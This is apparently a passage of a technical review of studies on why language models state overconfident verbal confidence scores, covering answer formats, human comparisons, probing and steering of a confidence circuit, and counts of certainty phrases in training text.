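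GPT-4o's confidence more likely fell to 63% because of the answer format than because of the questions alone. On the Chinese nursing exam, where its accuracy was slightly lower, it gave high scores almost throughout. In the format used here, a model has to give a number for each of the four options, so it can't put 95% on one without putting a total of 5% on the other three. Asking for several guesses with probabilities, which helped GPT-3.5 in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, also makes a model give numbers for alternatives.

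Lower scores did not make errors much easier to find. GPT-4o averaged 64.4% confidence when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. Across the 12 models, the difference ranged from about 6 points higher for right answers to 2 points higher for wrong ones. Omar and colleagues showed that models don't always give scores near the top, but they found the same weakness in ranking right answers above wrong ones that other studies had found with higher scores.

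The result also limits what we can learn about training from a benchmark. GPT-4o had the same training however the question was worded, so if the format can move its confidence from mostly high scores to an average of 63%, its training data alone can't determine how confident it sounds. The data could still have taught the model how to respond when told to give only a number.

Recent models can give mostly high ratings even on a scale that doesn't measure confidence. In January 2026, İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether studies of this surgery should always report each of 166 items. The models answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A panel of spine surgeons had already voted on the same items.

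GPT-5.2 chose one of the two most favourable answers for 95.8% of the items, Gemini for 87.3% and Claude for 81.3%. All three endorsed 31 items that fewer than half the surgeons had endorsed, with only one clear disagreement in the other direction. The models' ratings were too high but still informative, because they ranked the items in roughly the same order as the surgeons did, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.71.

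The format mattered here too. When İyigün and colleagues asked for a single digit on a sample of 40 items, the share of favourable answers fell by 30 points for GPT-5.2 and 15 for Gemini, but hardly changed for Claude. The new prompt also told the models not to decline, which may explain part of the drop. Agreeing with a proposal is different from being confident in an answer, but if a model tends to give high ratings when asked about the importance of surgical forceps, its confidence scores may be high partly because of a general habit with rating scales.

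### How people score the same questions

If models take their confidence from people, it is useful to compare the two on the same questions. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with generated yes-or-no questions that were unlikely to have appeared in training text. Five models answered the questions, and people recruited online each answered ten from a set of 2,000. Both the models and the people stated the probability that their answer was correct.

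People got 66% of the answers right and averaged 70% confidence, so they were overconfident by 4 points. All five models were overconfident by much more, from 20 points for OpenAI's o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. Their average confidence was very similar even though their accuracy differed widely. A gap of 60 points means GPT-3.5 was right at most 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The questions must have misled it, so its gap is probably a poor guide to its overconfidence on ordinary questions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are better comparisons because they were about as accurate as the people.

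When people stated 100% confidence, they were right 81% of the time, which made them about as overconfident as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were at that level. But people admitted uncertainty much more often than the models did. They gave a confidence of 50%, the score for a pure guess on a yes-or-no question, to nearly 35% of their answers. They were slightly underconfident on those answers, getting 54% of them right.

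This contrast counts against simple imitation, because a model that had learned how sure people are would give 50s as well as 100s. But people in an experiment have to give a score even when they are guessing, while writers can leave out whatever they don't know. The contrast therefore fits the assertion version of the training-data hypothesis. It fits the post-training version equally well, since raters could have removed the 50s later.

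Sun and colleagues found that a 10-point drop in stated confidence was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1, compared with about 5 points for people. They interpret the models' steeper decline as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which those who know less are also worse at noticing how little they know. They suggest that a model cannot detect what its training data left out.

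A narrower range of scores would produce the same steep decline. If a model expresses every degree of certainty within the top fifth of the scale, a small drop in its score corresponds to a large drop in accuracy. In that case, the model has some information about its own uncertainty but reports it on the wrong scale. The decline is consistent with both explanations, though a model with no information about the limits of its knowledge shouldn't show such a strong link between confidence and accuracy.

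People who see such scores may accept them without question. In a second experiment, participants answered a question, saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, depending on whether they also saw its confidence score, but the score itself brought no significant gain. Their overconfidence rose by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw the score.

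Sun and colleagues also grouped the answers by the model's confidence, with the low-confidence group running from 80% to 90%. Answers in that group made participants more overconfident but not more accurate, while answers scored above 90% did raise accuracy. The difference between 85% and 95% was therefore useful to know, but participants weren't told that 85% was a low score for these models.

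## Experiments on how a model arrives at its score

When a model states 90% confidence, the number may reflect an assessment of its answer, or it may be a default that the model gives after almost any answer. Benchmarks distinguish these cases poorly, because a model that assesses its answers badly and a model that doesn't assess them at all both give high scores to wrong answers. Experiments can distinguish them better by changing what is in the model's context when it writes the score. The score should change if it reflects an assessment, but not if it is a default. If it does change, researchers can check whether it changes with correctness or with something else.

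### Asking for the score before the answer

Xu and colleagues (a different team from the one that ran the nursing exam) tested whether producing an answer affects the score. In their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10, without answering them. It then answers the questions in a separate prompt. They tried this on Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level.

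The closest comparison is the paper's quiz prompt, which also gives the model ten questions at a time but asks it to answer them and estimate how many it got right. The ordinary prompt asks for one answer and one score. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over the nine sets of questions, recalculated from the results for each set because the paper's own averages swap the figures for Claude and GPT-4o.

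| Model | Ordinary prompt | Quiz prompt | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

All three models did better when they hadn't answered first, though GPT-4o's gain over the quiz prompt was under five points. The improvement came from the harder questions. On college biology, where Llama got 90% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.014 with the ordinary prompt to 0.171, because its confidence was now too low.

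Xu and colleagues' figures don't quite support the idea that the method simply replaces a high default with a lower one. The paper describes the scores of Llama and Claude as relatively flat and suggests that both models rely on a "standard" level of confidence, but their mean confidence differed considerably between subjects. ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the reported ECE and accuracy together limit what the mean can have been. Claude's mean was at most 43% on expert physics and at least 72% on college biology. The difference between the two subjects was at least 22 points for Llama and 29 for GPT-4o. With the ordinary prompt, Claude's mean confidence on expert physics was probably about 85%, close to its confidence on college biology.

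A smaller test with GPT-4o shows the contrast more clearly. It used 100 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, and 100 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for most models. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o got 74% of the first set right and 31% of the second, but its mean confidence rose from 77% to 87%. When it made its estimates without answering, they fell from 75% on the first set to 25% on the second, while its accuracy was 74% and 36%. (The ECE of 0.06 printed for the second set must be wrong, since 25% and 36% are 11 points apart.) There were only ten estimates per set, but a drop of 50 points is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-4o had information about which set was harder that its ordinary scores didn't reflect.

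However, an estimate for ten questions doesn't show which of the ten answers is wrong, and it can change for reasons unrelated to the answers. When Xu and colleagues told the models to play an expert, their estimates went up, and when the role was a layman, they went down. Accuracy stayed about the same. The models have evidently learned that experts sound surer than laymen, presumably from text. This gives some support to the idea that stated confidence can imitate people, but it doesn't show that models imitate anyone without an assigned role.

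It is unclear why answering first raises the score. Xu and colleagues propose that producing facts interferes with assessing them, so the model falls back on a typical confidence level, but they have not tested this.

### Showing the model other answers

People become less overconfident when they have to consider why they might be wrong. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tried something similar on nine models. Each model first answered a question freely and stated its confidence. It then saw the same question with four options: the right answer and three plausible wrong ones (distractors) written by GPT-4o mini.

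On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037 when the model was given answer options. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, because the options included the right answer. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 80% without the options and 77% with them. The fall in ECE would then come mostly from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. The same estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is 82% both times, although its accuracy rose from 20% to 65%.

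By this estimate, the nine models averaged between 70% and 89% confidence without options and between 77% and 82% with them. So accuracy rose closer to the scores. The scores behaved much more like a default than a judgement, since a model that could judge its answers should have been far less confident when it got one in ten right than when it got half right. To test whether distractors make a model more cautious, an experiment would need to show it alternatives without adding the right answer, so that accuracy stays the same.

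The result on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions, supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 90% to 96% when it saw the options, and its ECE also rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara's suggestion that seeing the options inflated its confidence can't fully explain this ECE, because at 95.6% accuracy, mean confidence can exceed accuracy by at most 4.4 points. Part of the ECE of 8.3 points must therefore come from answers on which GPT-4o was underconfident.

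In a debate, the opposition comes from someone arguing against the model. Researchers had two models debate over several turns and asked each for its chance of winning. Both sides claimed at least 75% in 61.7% of the debates. At most one side can win, so the two chances should average no more than 50%. The models could still have been calibrated overall, but only if the two sides in the remaining debates had claimed less than 10% each on average. This is unusually direct evidence of overconfidence because it needs no answer key. It is weaker evidence about factual questions, because a debater has a side to defend and a model may carry that role over into its estimate.

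### Reasoning before scoring

If a model gives a default score when it answers quickly, reasoning for longer might lead it to judge its confidence instead. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models became better calibrated as their reasoning went on. Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off, was significantly better calibrated with it on.

The researchers also gave ordinary chat models a prompt containing three examples of slow reasoning, copied from a reasoning model's work on other trivia questions. Calibration improved on both test sets and on all three measures. They conclude that the improvement comes from the slow reasoning itself, not from a property unique to reasoning models. The examples may also have shown the chat models how a more careful system uses the scale, so the chat models could have been imitating that use.

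A model can be better calibrated without using more of the scale. On the life-table test, reasoning models' confidence followed difficulty much more closely than chat models' did, but the three reasoning models given maths problems still seldom stated confidence below 50%. Reasoning seems to make scores respond to difficulty without making low scores common on every kind of question.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the training-data hypothesis. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 adds no training data, yet it changes how well the model's confidence scores match its accuracy. Whatever the model learned from its training data about sounding confident, its score can still depend on what it has just written.

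### Scores that predict what the model does next

A model's score could also measure how ready it is to stand by its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct, as Kumaran (2026) proposes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. He adapted his experiment from studies of rodents, in which an animal makes a choice and then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again.

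In the first phase, a model answers a question and rates its confidence, either on a labelled ten-step scale or from 0 to 100. Nothing in the prompt mentions a later decision. In the second phase, the model sees its answer again and chooses whether to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user will see the answer, or abstain, in which case the user will see "I don't know". Kumaran then uses AUROC to compare how well the first-phase score predicts whether the answer was right with how well it predicts whether the model committed to it.

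Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered two sets of questions without step-by-step reasoning: a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, and science questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with ten options. On the labelled scale, AUROC for correctness was between 0.53 and 0.65. AUROC for the decision was higher in all eight combinations of model and test, by a median of 0.13. Gemma 4's numerical scores on MMLU-Pro were useless for predicting either one, because it gave 100 to more than 98% of its answers.

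Unlike stated scores, the token probability a model gave to its chosen option predicted correctness (AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80) about as well as it predicted the decision. Stated scores also predicted the decision better than correctness in four reasoning models. Across four tests, the decision had the higher AUROC in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, by a median of 0.16. Long reasoning may improve calibration, but it didn't close this gap.

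Part of the gap could arise even if the score were a genuine estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate falls below 60%, the estimate will predict the decision perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed from each stated score the part that token probability could account for. If only random reporting error remained, the remainder should predict neither the decision nor correctness. On the labelled scale, it still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49.

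This test can't separate readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate of correctness that the model also acts on. A model might wrongly treat a name as familiar, rate its answer highly because of that, and later stand by the answer for the same reason. The mistake would then affect both the score and the decision, and the remainder would predict the decision but not correctness, as it did in the experiment. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence. Under either explanation, a high score is a better sign that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

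Kumaran also recorded Gemma 4's activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text, just after it had answered a SimpleQA question and before it saw the prompt about committing. He trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the later decision from these activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, trained to predict whether the answer was right, reached 0.66. On activations recorded before the answer, the two probes reached only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the later decision appeared once the model had produced an answer.

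The two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions in the activations, so moving along one barely changes position along the other. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report a similar separation between the directions for stated confidence and calibration.

Kumaran then changed the activations to test whether this affected the decision to abstain. He found the direction that separates high stated scores from low ones and removed the part it shared with token probability. Shifting Gemma 4's activations towards the low-score end of the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Shifting them the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom abstained to begin with. He tested this only in Gemma 4, because in Gemma 3 the directions for stated confidence and token probability overlapped too much to separate.

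An earlier paper by Kumaran and others, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gives further reason to doubt that the score is purely a default. In Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 7B, information about confidence appeared around the end of the answer, before the model had to state a number. The researchers conclude that the model works out its confidence while answering, stores it and retrieves it when asked, which would be unnecessary if it only produced a default number at the last moment.

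Models also seem to have better information about their errors than their scores show. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does. Together with GPT-4o's estimates for SimpleQA, this suggests that the problem is partly in how models turn what they have computed into a confidence score.

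### Tracing the high numbers inside two small models

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence scores. They used two small, open, post-trained models of about three billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered questions from PopQA (facts about people, places and works, some of them obscure), NQ-Open and MMLU. In a second step, each model rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 99.

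They first needed a measure that they could read off before the model wrote anything. A model gives every possible next token a raw value, its logit, and turns these values into probabilities. Zhao and colleagues took the average logit for a set of high numbers and subtracted the average for a set of low ones:

$$L = \operatorname{mean\,logit}\{70,75,80,85,90,99\} - \operatorname{mean\,logit}\{0,10,15,20,25,30\}.$$

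A large $L$ means that the model strongly favours a high score. Because $L$ is a difference between logits, a change that merely damages the model and lowers every logit together has little effect on it. When Zhao and colleagues altered the prompts, changes in $L$ correlated with changes in the scores the models wrote, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

The next experiment replaced the model's wrong answers with the correct ones and left the rest of each prompt unchanged. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". The altered prompt made it look as if Qwen had given the correct answer, "politician". If $L$ reflected correctness, it should have gone up.

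In some cases, the true answer made $L$ rise. Zhao and colleagues excluded these cases, along with those where $L$ changed little, and kept only the cases where the true answer made $L$ fall sharply, because opposite effects would have cancelled out in the next step. The rest of the analysis therefore describes a selected group of errors, in which the model was sure of a wrong answer and less sure of the right one.

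A control experiment explains the result for that group. On PopQA, swapping in the true answer lowered Qwen's $L$ by 8.5 on average. Swapping in a different wrong answer of the same type, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase, such as "board game", lowered it by 8.7. So $L$ fell because the model's own answer had been removed, and it made almost no difference whether the new answer was true. This fits Kumaran's results and the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own.

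The third step was to find which components caused the difference. A model of this kind consists of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of the text, and a block that processes the result (an MLP block). Zhao and colleagues treated these as points in a network with 527,743 connections in Qwen and 693,267 in Llama. They gave the connection from component $a$ to component $b$ the score

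$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{input}_b}\right|_{x_k}\cdot\bigl(\text{out}_a^{\text{own}}-\text{out}_a^{\text{swapped}}\bigr).$$

The bracket is the change in $a$'s output when the model's own answer replaces the swapped one. The derivative measures how sensitive $L$ is to small changes in $b$'s input, averaged over five points $x_k$ between the two prompts. A connection scores highly if its signal changes a lot and $L$ is sensitive to that change.

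The 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced more than 70% of the effect by themselves, and keeping more connections eventually raised this above 85%. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers. In each model, at least eight of the top ten components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the others.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues removed those 3,000 connections, which eliminated 74% to 79% of $L$ in their tests of both models on PopQA and NQ-Open. In Qwen on PopQA, $L$ fell by 7.9 from a starting value of 10.1. They also replaced the outputs of single components with those from the swapped prompt. Several early components that had scored highly had no effect of their own, so they were probably only passing signals along. Replacing all ten top components together lowered Qwen's $L$ on PopQA by about 8.5, as much as swapping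 the answer had.

$L$ is a preference for high numbers over low ones, and some of that preference may be justified when the answer is right. Removing 79% of it is therefore not the same as removing 79% of the overconfidence. The circuit was identified using only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the circuit is specific to unjustified confidence.

Zhao and colleagues compared the circuit that writes the confidence score with the one that produces the answer. In Qwen on PopQA, the two circuits shared only three of their top ten components. This supports their view that these models write the confidence score largely separately from retrieving the fact.

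### Whether steering made the scores more useful

Zhao and colleagues then used the circuit to correct the scores. For each of the top ten components, they calculated the average difference between its output with the model's own answer and its output with the swapped one. Just before the model wrote its score, they subtracted a multiple of this difference from the component's output. This is a form of steering, and the multiple is its strength. They applied the same correction to every question in the full sets, including those the model had answered correctly.

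On PopQA, the best steering strength cut ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. In a repeat on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.647 to 0.068. But the exam model that always stated 77% also had a low ECE. A model that always states a confidence equal to its accuracy $a$ has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, so steering has to produce a lower Brier score than that to show that the stated scores carry information about individual answers.

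Qwen's accuracy was about 17% on PopQA, 21% on NQ-Open and 62.5% on MMLU. The PopQA figure follows from Qwen's mean score of 66.1 and its ECE. The table compares Qwen's best Brier score under steering with the Brier score it would get by giving every question the same score.

| Questions | Brier score before steering | Best Brier score with steering | Constant score equal to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
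| PopQA | 0.430 | 0.130 | about 0.14 |
| NQ-Open | 0.485 | 0.159 | about 0.16 |
| MMLU | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

Steering removed most of the error on the first two sets, where Qwen had been very overconfident. But the steered scores were only slightly better than a constant score on PopQA, about as good on NQ-Open and clearly worse on MMLU.

Llama's result on PopQA, the most impressive by ECE, looks weaker still. At a strength of 0.5, its ECE was 0.063 and its Brier score 0.146. Raising the strength to 0.6 cut ECE to 0.020 but increased the Brier score to 0.161. Accuracy hadn't changed and calibration had improved, so under the earlier split of the Brier score into reliability and resolution, resolution must have fallen. This means the scores had become less informative about which answers were right. At higher strengths the Brier score stayed at about 0.163. Llama's figures suggest an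 accuracy near 20%, for which a constant score would give a Brier score of 0.16. At a strength of 0.6, Llama's scores therefore probably barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether steering makes the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so steering is unproven as a way to help someone find the wrong answers. They do compare it with standard corrections that adjust the scores afterwards. One of these, Platt scaling, fits a curve to the scores of graded answers. It brought Llama's ECE on PopQA down to 0.008, but it normally leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say that they weren't trying to beat such methods and see the lower ECE from steering as further evidence that the circuit drives the scores. It is good evidence of that, since changing ten components moved the scores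 a long way.

It is also unknown whether the circuit exists in larger models. Three billion parameters is small by current standards, and the only larger model tested, with seven billion, belongs to the same family as one of the first two.

### What a located circuit leaves open about the training data

Finding where a model computes something doesn't show how it learned to compute it. All training changes a model's parameters, so a habit copied from web pages and one rewarded by raters would both end up as components that make high scores more likely. In either case, these components could well be in the late layers, because the next token is determined there.

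The swap experiment counts against the version of the training-data hypothesis in which Qwen writes high numbers only because they are common in text. If that were the only reason, replacing Qwen's answer should have left $L$ roughly unchanged, but in the selected cases $L$ lost most of its value. Zhao and colleagues chose those cases for their large falls, so the result doesn't show how often a habit of writing common numbers is enough to explain a score. The habit could still explain many scores, since they hardly moved in the distractor experiment.

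The assertion version and the post-training version are both consistent with a score that follows the model's own answer. Writers mostly assert what they are prepared to stand by, so a model could learn from ordinary text to associate stating something with sounding sure. Developers could also create that association later by rewarding assistants that stand by their answers. Kumaran says his experiments don't identify the training that produced the pattern, and suggests that post-training may reward signals that govern caution and abstention without tying them to correctness. Zhao and colleagues also suspect post-training, but both of their main models had already been through it.

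They propose repeating the analysis on versions of one model saved before, during and after post-training. Base models are bad at following an instruction to rate their confidence, but $L$ can be measured without a written reply, using a prompt that ends where a number would come next. If the base model already had the same circuit at the same strength, post-training couldn't be the main cause. If the circuit appeared only later, the example answers, the preference labels and grading that rewards guessing would all remain possible causes.

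## Evidence from the training text

The number-frequency and assertion versions of the training-data hypothesis are claims about what people write, so researchers can check them against the text. Some have counted how often percentages and phrases like "I'm sure" appear in large collections of text. Others have searched a model's training data for examples that might have shaped a confidence score the model stated.

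### Percentages in the Pile

Zhou and colleagues counted percentages in the Pile, a large public collection of text for pre-training. In the first million samples, the frequencies spiked at 0%, 50%, 95% and 100%, with further peaks at the other multiples of five.

Models write 95 far more often than 94, and round numbers are also more common than their neighbors in the text they learn from. This match supports the part of the number-frequency version that concerns round numbers.

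This evidence gives much weaker support to the idea that frequency makes the scores high. If models reproduced common percentages, 50 would be one of their most common scores and 0 would appear regularly. But the most common score from each of Dai and Wang's six models was 90, 95 or 100. Ulmer and colleagues also cite a count by Woodin and others of numbers in the British National Corpus, where small numbers were more common than large ones, so frequency alone should make a model lean towards low scores.

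A defender of the number-frequency version could reply that the overall count is the wrong one to use. A model learns how likely "95" is in a given context, and many percentages in the Pile have nothing to do with how sure anyone is. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of "100% organic" and "width:100%", a common instruction in computer code. They also mention "95% confidence interval", a standard phrase in statistics. That phrase is a plausible source of high scores because it puts 95% next to the word "confidence", which is also in most prompts that ask for a score. But Zhou and colleagues don't measure how much it contributes.

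A more relevant count would cover only the numbers people use to describe their own certainty. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) plots phrases of the form "X% sure" in a collection of Reddit conversations, alongside all percentages in Reddit text, Wikipedia text and a set of reading exams. Percentages in the Reddit text were spread more widely and more unevenly than the models' scores. So people often write the numbers that models report most, but they also write many numbers that models hardly use.

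### What people mean by "100%"

Zhou and colleagues then looked at how people use "100%" in question and answer posts. They left out computer code and read 50 examples from questions and 50 from answers. Of these 100, 44 contained a negation, such as "never be 100% accurate", and half of those 44 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three of the 100 expressed full certainty. The sample is small, so the true share of uses that express full certainty could be from about 1% to 8%.

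When these writers used "100%" to describe how sure they were, they were usually saying that they weren't completely sure. Learning the phrase in context would probably not lead a model to assign 100% to its own guesses. This text could have that effect only if the model learned the number without the "not".

The sample isn't a clear source of low scores either. Someone who writes "I'm not 100% sure" may well be 80% or 90% sure, and such text contains no number from which a model could learn how sure the writer was.

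### Who sounds sure on Stack Exchange

The assertion version predicts that people who answer questions will sound sure. Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this in the Pile's text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They counted seven expressions of certainty and five of uncertainty. The table gives uses per million words, with similar expressions combined.

| Expression | In questions | In answers |
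|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| "I'm sure", "I am sure" | 25.1 | 19.5 |
| "It must be" | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| "I'm certain", "I am certain" | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **All expressions of certainty** | **280** | **104** |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| "It should be" | 34.3 | 68.2 |
| "It could be", "it might be", "maybe it's" | 25.8 | 65.3 |
| **All expressions of uncertainty** | **222** | **436** |

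(The seventh expression of certainty, "evidently it's", was too rare to affect the totals.)

People answering questions hedged about twice as often as people asking them, and expressed certainty less than half as often. This is evidence against the simple explanation that models sound sure because the people who answer questions say they are sure.

However, the difference in certainty depends on a single phrase, "I know", which accounts for 245 of the 280 expressions of certainty in questions and 69 of the 104 in answers. Without it, the rate is 34.4 per million words in questions and 34.7 in answers. "I know" often has little to do with confidence in an answer. A person asking for help might write "I know how to sort a list, but this one has gaps" to show what they don't need explained.

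The difference in hedging is more robust. Even without "I think" and "it should be", hedges are two and a half times as common in answers as in questions. Some hedges are only polite, though. In a sample of answers containing "I think", Zhou and colleagues found 25 uses that politely gave an instruction or a correction, such as "I think this should work for you". In questions, they found 34 uses of "I'm sure" that admitted ignorance or showed that the writer belonged to the group, such as "I'm sure it's a simple error".

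The counts also leave out plain statements with no marker of confidence, which are what the assertion version says models learn from. There were about 64 of these hedges and 15 of these expressions of certainty per thousand answers, so at least 92% of answers contained none of the twelve expressions. Some of those answers will have hedged in other ways, with "probably" or "I'd guess", but many must have stated something without any marker.

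A count of phrases also misses people who stayed silent. Suppose 1,000 people read a question, ten answer it, and one of the ten hedges. One answer in ten then expresses doubt, but the other 990 people, who may have had no idea, wrote nothing. The Stack Exchange figures are therefore evidence against the idea that answerers exaggerate their certainty, but they hardly test the idea that ignorance goes unrecorded.

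### Whether models repeat these patterns

Zhou and colleagues made their counts to explain a surprising result. They gave GPT-3 trivia questions and started its answer with one of fifty phrases, such as "I'm certain it's" or "maybe it's". Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-3 got 47% right after a hedge and 40% after an expression of certainty. They also tested five other models, including GPT-4, on one of the four sets, and almost all of them were again significantly more accurate after hedges than after expressions of certainty.

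Numbers had a similar effect. GPT-3 answered 57% of one question set correctly after the phrase "I'm 90% sure it's". Zhou and colleagues compared 90% with 100% in 28 combinations of phrase and question set. In 21 of them, the model gave the right answer a lower probability after 100% than after 90%.

The paper's explanation is that models copy how people use these phrases. If expressions of certainty appear mostly in questions, the text that follows them is less likely to contain a right answer. This explanation fits some phrases better than others. The losses came mainly from verbs such as "know" and "realize", and "I know" is also the main reason certainty is so much more common in questions. "I'm sure" is nearly as common in answers as in questions, so the counts give little reason to expect it to do harm.

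A smaller experiment tests stated confidence more directly, because the model chose the phrases itself. Zhou and colleagues showed GPT-3 about 50 solved examples that expressed certainty only if the model had given the right answer a probability above 50%. GPT-3 then answered 100 new questions and got about 79% right whether or not it expressed certainty. With examples that instead hedged the less probable answers, it got 74% right when it hedged and 83% when it didn't. So its hedges helped somewhat in identifying wrong answers, but its expressions of certainty didn't. We would expect this if people often write "I'm sure" for reasons other than being right, though 50 examples in a prompt are a weak test of what a model can learn.

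Ulmer and colleagues looked for the same kind of link in more recent models. They counted percentages and about 300 words and phrases in 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific preprints, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 out-of-copyright books. How often each expression appeared depended heavily on the kind of text. News articles contained "100%" exceptionally often, and many of these uses were in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty. Books and Reddit comments contained "50%" much more often than the preprints did.

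They then put questions from MMLU to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and let each model express its confidence in words, as a percentage or not at all. They compared the models' usage with each kind of text using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two lists rank the expressions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. $\tau$ was between 0.33 and 0.53 for words and phrases, and between 0.06 and 0.47 for percentages. Leaving ties aside, a $\tau$ of 0.47 means that about 74% of pairs of percentages are in the same order in both lists, and a $\tau$ of 0.06 means that about 53% are, barely better than chance.

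The result for words is weak evidence about confidence because the list includes "will", "should", "can" and "may". These words are common in almost any English text, so any model that writes ordinary English will produce a positive correlation. The percentages are a better test, but their correlation ranges from almost zero to moderate, and the models may not have trained on this text.

Ulmer and colleagues' experiment with roles gives better evidence that models pick up human habits of expressing doubt. People hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status. The experiment put 250 trivia questions to the same six models in different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When they addressed a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty,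 often in both words and numbers. The questions were identical, so the change can't reflect a difference in knowledge. The models hedged more because they were imitating a human convention.

### Example answers and number habits after pre-training

Ulmer and colleagues also counted expressions in four public datasets of example answers for post-training: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. In 10,000 examples from each, expressions of certainty outnumbered expressions of doubt in every dataset except Tülu 3, so three of the four have the imbalance that the post-training version of the explanation requires.

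The result depends on how the expressions are sorted. In every dataset except Aya, more than half of them were neutral or ambiguous. Ulmer and colleagues count "likely" and "I believe" as expressions of certainty, whereas Zhou and colleagues treat "I believe" as a sign of less commitment, so "I believe it's Paris" would count as certainty in one study and doubt in the other. The imbalance would be more convincing if it also appeared with a stricter list of expressions.

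Two studies of numbers suggest that post-training can change how number frequencies affect a model. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) examined token probabilities for prompts that contain two numbers. Base models were less well calibrated when one number was much more common than the other, as we would expect if frequency distorts these probabilities. In models trained to follow instructions, a larger difference in frequency went with better calibration. An effect of number frequency in a base model therefore need not carry over to the assistant built from it. Because the study concerns token probabilities, it doesn't show how either kind of model would state its confidence.

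*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined how models choose a number from a range. Instruction-tuned models avoided round numbers, but base models didn't, so post-training can create a number preference that pre-training didn't. When giving confidence scores, post-trained models do the opposite and strongly favor multiples of five. The overall frequency of numbers in text can't explain both patterns. Models must have learned which numbers suit which task, and they could have learned the ones that suit a confidence score in either pre-training or post-training.

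### Tracing a score to training examples

Counting shows which expressions are common, but it can't show that any of them affected a particular score. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to make that connection with their method, TracVC. They mainly studied OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and used 4,817 questions from five sets. For each question, the method has five steps:

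1. The model answers the question. A second prompt then asks for the probability that the answer is correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0.
2. A search engine finds the ten training examples whose words best match the question and answer. These are the content examples.
3. The same search engine finds the ten examples that best match the wording of the confidence prompt and the stated score. These are the confidence examples.
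4. For each of the 20 examples, the researchers estimate how much it influences the model's output.
5. They compare every content example with every confidence example and count how often each kind has the higher influence.

They ran the searches separately on pre-training and post-training data.

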